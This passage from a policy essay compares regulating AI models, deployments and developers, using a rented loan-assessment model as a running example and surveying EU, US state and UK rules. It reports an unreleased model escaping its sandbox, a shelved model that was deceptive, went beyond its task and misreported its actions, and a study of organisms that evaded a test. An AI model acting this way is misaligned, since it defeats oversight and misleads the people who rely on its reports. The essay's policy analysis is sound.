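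The case doesn't establish that AI made the strike more likely. People can make the same mistake from the same intelligence, and O'Connor recalls that in 1988 an American warship without any AI shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. AI may instead have changed the speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the systems give them. This would make them like the lender's hurried officers, though nobody outside the military knows what share of errors the operators catch.

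The missing records are also a problem for anyone who would approve deployments. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about a different strike, a US military spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). A model's supplier may not know either. Amnesty International USA cites an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Only the deployer could have kept the records that an examiner would need.

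### Regulating use and not development

In politics, the context argument usually appears as advice to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. The magazine IEEE Spectrum published an article titled *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) is one of the fuller statements of the argument. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published it on its website.

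Perault's first argument is historical. No single law governs how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. American lawmakers held people responsible for how they used the internet and email without regulating the basic protocols. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers.

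The second argument is about competition. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with complicated rules on model development, but a startup can't. Perault expects that under such rules fewer companies would be able to build models and consumers would have less choice.

Perault also argues that rules on development don't directly protect anyone. He would rely mainly on enforcing existing laws, as the essay on GPT-4o also proposes. Enforcing them may mean training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. He would add new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs.

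The history is selective because it leaves out aircraft and drugs, which need approval in advance. Governments tend to regulate how companies make things when a defect could kill many people and the user can't detect it. The two sides dispute whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or an aircraft, so the analogy can't settle their disagreement.

The concern about startups is more persuasive, and Andreessen Horowitz's financial interest in them doesn't make it wrong. But a startup that sells a loan-assessment product to 30 lenders might find it harder to survive 30 separate deployment approvals than one approval of the underlying model, which the model's developer would pay for.

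However, Perault wants the law to punish harmful conduct after it happens, so the lender wouldn't need approval to deploy its model. This is much weaker control than the context argument's conclusion requires. If the lender's errors fell mainly on one ethnic group, the applicants affected might have a claim under civil rights law. But an applicant whose payslip the model misread may have no legal claim, and probably wouldn't know about the mistake. A court might never consider the difference between 80 wrong decisions and 160.

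### Why checking deployments isn't enough

The two premises are mostly true. Harm depends heavily on context, and testing a model alone leaves much of that context out, so somebody should check deployments wherever mistakes would be serious. But concluding that nobody needs to check models requires a further premise, that examiners of deployments would find everything an examiner of the model would.

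Reviews of individual deployments would probably miss the full harm from an error that many deployments share. Suppose 50 lenders rent the same model, and it wrongly rejects a certain kind of self-employed applicant. McDermid and colleagues use the term "common mode failure" for several systems failing in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. Each lender's examiner might see a few errors and consider them tolerable. An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can normally try another, but here the other lenders may make the same mistake. No single deployment review would show that these applicants couldn't borrow anywhere.

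Fifty examiners would also have to repeat many of the same tests, mostly without access to the model's internals. None of them could examine risks that arise before the developer has any customers, or risks from users who never seek approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw the stronger conclusion. They say that testing and training models for safety isn't useless, but that safety work has to be much broader. An authority could accept everything in their essay, require the lender to show that its loan officers catch the model's mistakes, and still want to examine the model.

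## The argument that some risks must be checked in the model or the developer

Approving deployments works only when an identifiable deployer asks for permission before anything goes wrong. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before any customer uses it. A thief who copies the model won't apply for approval, and neither will a criminal who downloads a published model or rents one under a false name. Much of the case for checking models or developers depends on situations like these.

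### A developer's use of its own model

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that checking a finished AI model before release could be too late, because a model under development might escape its test environment by exploiting a hardware fault or manipulating the staff. A car with a faulty brake line, by contrast, is little danger to the public until it is on the road.

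This was mostly a prediction in 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI also disclosed preliminary evidence, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity capability. An authority that approved only customers' deployments would have had no application to examine in either case.

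Developers also deliberately use models inside the company. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain. But even half that share would be an important use of AI, and it happens before Anthropic sells the resulting models.

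Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced these measurements, also reports on how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it allocates computing power. At present, outsiders mostly know what developers choose to tell them. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

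*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) is the most detailed study of how the law treats this kind of use. It points out that a model can be much less restricted inside the company than outside it. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request. Staff may let a model read private code, run programs on company servers or start training runs, and some employees can rewrite its standing instructions. The consumer lender's rented model can only recommend loan decisions, so an examiner who approved the lender's process would learn almost nothing about what the same model might do with these permissions.

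Kwon and Casper compared two American state laws, a federal bill and the EU's rules, and found three gaps. Research can turn into deployment without anyone announcing it, and the state laws cover "extensive" internal use without defining the word. Internal models change between assessments. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company can describe each change as too small to report.

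The remaining gap is circular. Regulators may need to know how capable a model is, or how much computing power went into it, to show that the law covers it, but they may have no authority to demand this information until they have shown that it does. Users and researchers soon reveal a lot about a product once a company releases it, but they can't do this for a model that is never released.

Supporters of deployment approval can reasonably reply that internal deployment is still deployment. An authority could require a developer to get permission before letting a model write production code or run experiments. The examination might even be easier than the lender's, because the same company develops and deploys the model, as is typical at a bank with its own credit models.

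Kwon and Casper similarly suggest that internal systems should have to meet the same safety and security requirements as comparable systems that a company offers to customers. The duty could depend on how the company uses the system, such as whether it relies on the system's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. It could instead apply once the total computing power used to run the system passes a limit. A regulator could verify this more easily, but it might be a poor guide to risk.

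The reply refutes the claim that deployment approval must always come too late, but it is less convincing as a description of how approval would work. A bank asks its supervisor to approve its models because approval can reduce its capital requirement. A developer that already uses a model internally gains nothing by reporting it, so the authority would need inspectors, whistleblowers or a penalty. One penalty Kwon and Casper mention is to stop a company from releasing products until it shows that its internal use complies. If a model changes every day, approving each version is impractical, and the authority would end up supervising the company continuously.

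Some of the danger also arises during training, before the model is put to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wants this documentation to amount to a safety case, but treats that as an aspiration for now.

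McDermid and colleagues say that a safety case must specify an application and its environment. A training run has an environment, which consists of the sandbox, the monitoring software and the staff who can stop the run. The deployment side's methods can therefore work during training, provided somebody applies them to the developer's laboratory. OpenAI already divides its safeguards in a similar way, by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that during research, the company contains models in sandboxes. In internal use, it tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and monitors them closely, and once customers have access, it protects against misuse.

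### Theft and published weights

A model's *weights* are its trained parameters. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or account monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Kwon and Casper list several ways developers can make theft harder, including computers with no internet connection, strict limits on who can use the model, hardware that prevents copying, monitoring of staff and checks on suppliers. These precautions cost money and slow the work. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason to skimp on them, even though its internal models may be more capable than anything it has released and so more attractive to steal.

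An authority that approved deployments could usefully require every customer holding a copy of the weights to protect it. If 50 customers each had a 1% chance of having their copy stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, there would be a 39% chance of at least one theft. But a customer who rents the model over the internet, like the lender, has no copy of the weights. The developer does, and inspecting customers does nothing to protect the developer's copy.

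Still, theft is a better argument for examining developers than for certifying models. Testing a model's behavior can show how much damage a thief could do with it, and so how much security it needs, but not whether the developer has that security. Theft also need not involve the certified model. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a foreign adversary might steal a valuable training method and use it to build powerful models of its own.

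Some developers publish their models' weights. Anderljung and colleagues gave the rapid spread of models as one reason to regulate frontier AI, because it lets people get around safeguards. A developer can attach a licence that prohibits harmful uses, but criminals will ignore it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Deployment approval still works for organisations that obey the law when a model's weights are published. A hospital that runs an open model can apply for approval just like a hospital that rents access to a closed one. It may even have better evidence, because its engineers can examine the model's internals, which a renter's engineers can't do.

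Certifying deployments doesn't reach people who won't apply for certification. Supporters of that approach can cite Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to defend the places that criminals attack. This works well against phishing, where an occasional failure is usually tolerable. It is a much weaker answer if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since a single success might kill a great many people. The last chance to prevent such misuse with certainty is before the developer publishes the weights.

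An examiner at that stage would also have to test what the model could do without its refusals, because someone who downloads it can remove them. Even a perfect check would cover only developers within the authority's reach, and a dangerous model published in another country would be just as easy to download. The targets therefore need defences whether or not an authority checks models.

### Users who will never apply

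Most misuse doesn't require a copy of the weights. A fraudster can open a chatbot account and lie about the purpose. Anderljung and colleagues treated this as a separate problem from the spread of models, because developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model that anyone can use.

But a public chatbot is a deployment, and an identifiable company operates it. An authority could require that company to watch for suspicious accounts, or could restrict who gets access. The US government tried the second approach in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Under an arrangement like this, users can get the model only if they apply for it.

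For a rented model with few customers, this is probably enough to answer the objection about users who don't apply. It doesn't remove the need to examine the model, because somebody first had to decide that GPT-5.6 was dangerous enough to justify the effort. It also becomes harder as the number of customers grows. An approved company may have thousands of employees, and a criminal could gain access with any one of their passwords.

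### One flaw in every deployment

Another argument for testing models applies even when every user is honest. A flaw in a model can reach every deployment built on it, so one test before release might make many later tests unnecessary. The previous section described 50 lenders whose shared model wrongly rejected the same applicants. Fifty examiners might eventually notice the error, but they couldn't repair the model. A lender can rewrite the model's instructions or add a filter, but only the developer can retrain a model it rents out.

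Suppose 1,000 organisations will use a model with a hidden flaw, and a competent test has an 80% chance of finding it. If the developer runs the test before release and fixes the flaws it finds, there is an 80% chance that no organisation receives the flaw. If examiners instead test each deployment separately, they will do 1,000 times as much testing and still miss the flaw in about 200 deployments.

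In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within the limits of its task and in telling users what work it had done. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cites the Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always disclose its actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model was willing to go beyond the original request without asking for directions.

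These are good examples of shared flaws. If the lender had rented this model, it might have read a recommendation supposedly based on a credit file the model hadn't opened. The lender's examiner could have taken months to discover this, as could every other customer's examiner.

Supporters of deployment approval might answer that OpenAI withheld the model from people who could have used it safely. A model that exceeds its task is dangerous if it can send payments or delete files, but much less so if it can only return text to a loan officer. Approving each deployment separately could have allowed the text-only use and prohibited the other. This is a fair point about overstepping, but it doesn't work for misreporting, because the loan officer relies on the model's account of its reasons.

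The case is also weak evidence for official certification. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so nobody knows whether an outside body would have reached the same conclusion or whether a company in more financial difficulty would have released the model. Jain said OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it gives to users. This suggests a model could fail the test for release and still be good enough for internal use, where it might have many more permissions.

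A deeper objection to relying on one early test is that it can miss a flaw in every deployment at once. In the example of the 1,000 organisations, both approaches leave an average of 200 deployments with the flaw, but the single test has a 20% chance of leaving it in all 1,000. Separate examiners would hardly ever all miss it, and if they shared what they found, the developer could fix it for everyone. Even if each examiner had only a 5% chance of noticing the flaw, at least one of 50 would notice it 92% of the time, provided they worked independently. Examiners who all ran the same standard tests would tend to miss the same things.

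Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Korzekwa recounts an early example from Charles Ofria, a researcher who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria's program tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. A model that could do the same would pass one central test and then misbehave for every customer. Korzekwa considered verifying that a highly capable AI is safe an unsolved problem.

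Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment when significant new information about a model's capabilities appears after release, partly because users find new ways to get more out of the model. That seems right here. An early test is worth doing because it takes little effort relative to the number of deployments it protects, but somebody has to collect reports from those deployments to find out what the test missed.

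### Too many deployments to approve

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Most of them aren't running anything that an authority would want to review. But if one in 10,000 were, OpenAI's customers alone would submit 120,000 applications for approval.

The ECB's inspections of bank models took teams of about nine people an average of 30 weeks. If everyone worked full-time, each inspection took 270 weeks of work. At that rate, 120,000 inspections would take about 700,000 people a full year. Reviews that took a tenth of the effort would still need about 70,000 people, more than the roughly 60,000 bank examiners that Carpenter and Ezell counted in US government agencies. The fraction of users here is invented, but the example shows how quickly the workload becomes unmanageable.

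An authority could reduce the staffing problem by approving only high-stakes deployments, such as lending, medical treatment or the control of power stations. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday wouldn't need permission. The authority could also approve a standard loan-assessment product once and then make a shorter check at each lender. With both measures, a government could probably afford the staff it needed.

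It is hard to define which uses of AI should require an assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. They think even writing the job description with a language model might have counted. But a narrower bill could cover only the decision to hire or reject someone, so the example mainly shows that such bills need careful drafting.

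Small risks can also add up. If a flaw seriously harmed one in 100,000 of OpenAI's weekly users, it would harm 12,000 people each week, perhaps none of whom were doing anything that seemed to need a licence. The authority should treat ChatGPT as one enormous high-stakes deployment, as the deployment side can argue, but examining ChatGPT would largely mean examining OpenAI's models and how OpenAI runs them.

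### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with much of the argument about context. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", and that safety often depends on the systems and processes around the model. But they expect frontier developers to build and control most of the widely used systems, at least for the foreseeable future, so they would make the developer the main target of regulation.

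One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to rules about models is that a law has to define which models it covers. The usual measure is the computing power used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 mathematical operations. In the same month OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but they think it was almost certainly below the threshold. It can also do better when its user gives it more time to think, and the threshold doesn't count the computing power used for that.

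Even counting the operations is difficult. A training run may crash and restart from an earlier point, and officials would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. A large model might design a much more efficient small one, and it isn't clear whether the same legal status should apply to both. If a law instead covered any model that showed a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. German banks had a similar reason to report low risks once their own estimates determined how much capital they had to hold.

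Rules about individual models can also miss dangers that come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful autonomous model that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could be dangerous. A flawed model could also damage other models if the developer uses it to train successors or to monitor the company's security. And a company might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a dangerous project, which no test of a model would detect.

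Ball and Ramakrishnan object to rules about use mainly because the rules apply to the wrong people. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers will rarely be able to detect this and may be the ones it deceives. Legislators would also have to predict how people will use a technology whose uses change constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the economic benefits of AI depend on many people experimenting, but the paperwork could discourage firms from adopting it or lead senior managers to take over decisions about it.

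Supporters of supervising the developer compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. Supervising the developer also avoids some problems of definition, such as whether an update counts as a new model. The developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and sooner when it made a decision likely to add substantial risk.

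Advocates of the other approaches can reasonably answer that a computing threshold can be useful without being accurate if officials use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often relies on rough proxies, and that supervising a developer will involve many of the same questions about its models. Advocates of checking deployments can also answer that examining OpenAI's procedures would never reveal whether a lender's hurried officers catch mistakes. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that assessments might be reasonable where a bank uses AI to decide on loans, so they disagree with these advocates less about lending than about risks such as deception and biological weapons.

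They consider two objections to their proposal. One is that a company might avoid the $1 billion spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, for example by having four of them spend $300 million each. They reply, convincingly, that banking regulators already handle this by treating companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice.

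The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers too small for the law to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most advanced models would still pose distinctive risks. That is true, but they admit that they have no very good answer for smaller developers. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and doubt that strict controls on possessing models would work without close international cooperation.

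Their own example of o1-mini strengthens this objection. If a small model can outperform many larger ones, a company that spends much less than $1 billion a year might eventually build a dangerous model too.

Bank supervision suggests that a further weakness is that officials with authority to examine any part of a company still have to choose where to look, and they need enough staff to do it. The FSA supervised HBOS as a whole company, yet the regulator's specialists concentrated on credit models and its supervision team underestimated the danger of the bank's property lending.

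Supervising large developers is still the best way to address the risks of internal deployment and theft, where most of the evidence is inside the company. It offers little protection against a small developer that publishes a dangerous model. To prevent that, a government would need a separate rule requiring tests before anyone publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model, however little its developer spends. Officials would again have to define which models are capable enough.

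## What current rules attach to

Governments differ in what they regulate. The EU has separate rules for models and for systems. Three American states regulate developers, while Britain mostly leaves AI to the regulators of the industries that use it. American bank supervisors want banks to judge each model together with its use, but their guidance excludes generative AI, the kind the consumer lender rents.

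### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act would apply to the lender's loan process twice, once through the model and once through the system.

The first track covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models must also test them (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, but providers don't need its approval to release a model.

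The second track covers *high-risk systems*, which the Act defines largely by their use. These uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the lender's system qualifies regardless of how much computing power went into the model. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, make it accurate enough for its purpose and design it so that people can oversee it. Because the lender assembled the system for its own use, it would be the provider and have these duties. As the deployer, it would also have to monitor the system in operation and assign competent staff to oversee it.

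For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, so it issues a declaration rather than receiving a certificate. The national financial supervisor can inspect the system later.

The Act comes closest to examining a deployment in its *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Before a lender first uses a credit-scoring system, it must describe the process in which it will use the system, the people the system may affect, the harms they might suffer and how humans will oversee it. It then notifies the authority of the results. The assessment would at least cover the loan officers, but the lender could complete it by describing how they review recommendations, without measuring how many mistakes they catch.

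The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing them entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so until December 2027 the AI Act puts duties on the company that supplies the lender's model but hardly any on the lender, which still has to obey older laws on data protection and consumer credit.

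### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the most significant difference, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the deadlines for reporting incidents.

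| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

New York has put its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

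The central document in each state is the developer's safety framework. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the framework to describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages internal use of the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

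Illinois defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused the incident in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that wrongly rejected every self-employed applicant in the state would not meet this definition.

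From January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state accepts it without the safety check that a licence might require.

The audit is more demanding. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must assess the company's internal controls and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit covers compliance rather than safety. Suppose a company's framework promised one hour of testing for each new model. If the company had always done that testing, the auditor could report that it had kept its promise, and the law would not require the auditor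 to decide whether an hour is enough.

### Britain regulates the user

Britain has no general AI law. Under a policy the government set out in a 2023 white paper, existing regulators apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields.

A British consumer lender would answer to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. The FCA could ask for records of refused applications and might discover that hurried officers were approving almost everything the model recommended. It would be examining the deployment, where such a mistake is visible. But the lender doesn't need the FCA's permission to start using the model, so the FCA might look only after complaints arrived. The FCA also ordinarily has no authority over the company that trained the model.

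The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with the developers' agreement. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, which could put duties on developers. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to be agreed first.

### What American bank supervisors ask about models

American bank supervisors have explained why a model's risk depends on its use. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued SR 26-2, guidance on *model risk*, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because of its models. It replaces SR 11-7, the standard reference since 2011 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

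SR 11-7 traced model risk to errors in the model and to incorrect or inappropriate use of it. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, builds on this idea. A bank should consider a model's inherent risk, which depends on factors such as complexity and data quality, as well as how much of the bank's business depends on the output and for what purpose. The agencies write that similar models at two banks may present different risks, and that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it. A bank that wants to use a model for a new purpose should consider further analysis and review its existing controls.

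The guidance also covers models that banks buy from other companies. The seller may not reveal the code, data or methods, which is the problem the lender faces with its rented model. The bank should still learn what it can about the design, have someone validate the model, and compare its output with actual outcomes.

However, a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies explain that both are novel and changing fast. So a bank that judges loan applicants with a conventional statistical scorecard has detailed guidance on validating it, but the guidance no longer applies if the bank replaces the scorecard with a frontier model. SR 11-7 may not have covered this use either, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a written recommendation to decline a loan may not count as such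 an estimate.

The agencies tell banks to let their general risk management determine the controls for the excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI remains subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general, and that the agencies plan to seek public comment on banks' use of it. An article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must meanwhile sort out many of the problems themselves.

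The exclusion is hard to justify for loan decisions. A bank can compare a frontier model's approvals with later repayments, as it would for a scorecard, and the agencies' advice about purpose and misuse doesn't depend on how a model works. Their hesitation over agents that take many different actions is easier to understand, because a validator may have no single outcome to check.

The agencies' guidance is weaker than the use test. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. A European bank that fails the use test can lose permission to use its own estimates to calculate its capital requirements.

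### Amodei's outline for a federal law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of progress. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which would be subject to the law.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal under which a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or deploy one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a commercial release, and could also stop training or internal deployment. Evaluators would have roughly the same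 access to a company's safety practices as its employees have. After finishing a much more capable model, a company might have to wait before using it to improve future ones.

The outline therefore combines approval of the model with supervision of the developer. It would address internal deployment much more directly than the state laws, which require a company to report on its internal use but give officials no power to stop it. But Amodei's tests focus on national security, so a model that falsely reported reading a credit file might pass them. The outline also puts no duties on the lender.

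Critics have mostly attacked Amodei's motives and the speed limit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an earlier essay in which Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank regulation. Karpf argues that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

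The November outline answers part of this objection by giving the government power to block models. Karpf's point about penalties still applies to the state laws. In Illinois a first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The ECB's limitations on bank models added billions of euros to capital requirements, which gave banks a far stronger reason to comply.

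Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the plan doesn't go far enough. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an international agreement and would pause AI research and development while seeking one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

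If Lifland is right, what regulators certify matters less than how fast companies build new models. But an international agreement would still need someone to check that developers kept to it, and much of the evidence would be inside the companies.

### Independent verification organisations

Under several other proposals, private bodies called *independent verification organisations* would do the checking, and the government would decide which bodies are competent. Fathom, which has spent two years developing the idea, argues for it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom cites the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law of June 2026 under which a federal agency would license these organisations to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk.

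In July the draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that the bill would separate two jobs. A verification organisation would decide whether a very large developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed, and an auditor would check whether the developer followed it. The imaginary framework with one hour of testing could pass the audit but should fail the verification.

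The federal bill would also count more events as critical incidents than Illinois does. Illinois counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, although it counts some kinds of deception by a model without any injury. The bill would count theft or loss of control without requiring death or injury. The sandbox escape that led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026 would probably be reportable under the bill but might not be in Illinois.

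California's legislature has passed its own version, SB 813, which would certify verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). According to a California State Assembly analysis, the audits would cover "an AI system or model", so a verifier could examine the lender's instructions, tool and filter as well as the model. The definition doesn't mention the loan officers. Virginia has only asked officials to study whether such a scheme is feasible (DLA Piper, 2026).

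Money is the main difficulty. Stan reports that METR, an independent evaluator, used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, with credits that OpenAI had paid for. Few independent bodies could afford this often. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on developers' own evaluations or on assessors the developers select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

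The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Under the June draft, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, large developers would undergo two audits a year, and the verification organisations would have a shield against liability. The shield makes the concern more serious, because a verifier that approved a bad framework might lose little apart from its reputation and licence. The use test at least tries to rely on someone who loses money when the estimates are wrong.

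A shield may still be necessary. Without one, a small verifier could go bankrupt after a single disaster at a company hundreds of times its size, and competent organisations might refuse the work. The government could reduce the risk of lenient verdicts by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry, so that strict verifiers wouldn't lose customers.

### The regimes side by side

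In this table, internal use means a developer's use of its own models.

| Regime | What is examined | What triggers the duty | Who judges the evidence | Is internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | General-purpose model | Supplying it in the EU, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Provider, overseen by the AI Office | Partly |
| EU AI Act, systems (mostly from December 2027) | System, with an impact assessment by some deployers | A listed use, such as credit scoring | For credit scoring, the provider, with later inspection possible | Only for a listed use |
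| California SB 53 | Developer's framework and reports | Training above 10^26 operations, mainly for companies with revenue above $500 million | Developer, with enforcement by the state | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer's framework and reports | As in California | Developer, overseen by a state office | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's framework, reports and compliance | As in California | Auditor chosen by the developer | Yes |
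| UK | Conduct of firms that use AI | A regulated activity, such as lending | The industry's regulator | No specific rule |
| SR 26-2 | A bank's model and its use | Significant use of models, mainly at large banks | Bank's validators and supervisors | No |
| Amodei's outline (proposed) | Model and developer | Training, internal deployment or release | Government or licensed testers | Yes |
| Independent verification (proposed) | Developer's framework, or a model or system | Depends on the bill | Licensed or certified private body | Depends on the bill |

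### What nobody would examine at the lender

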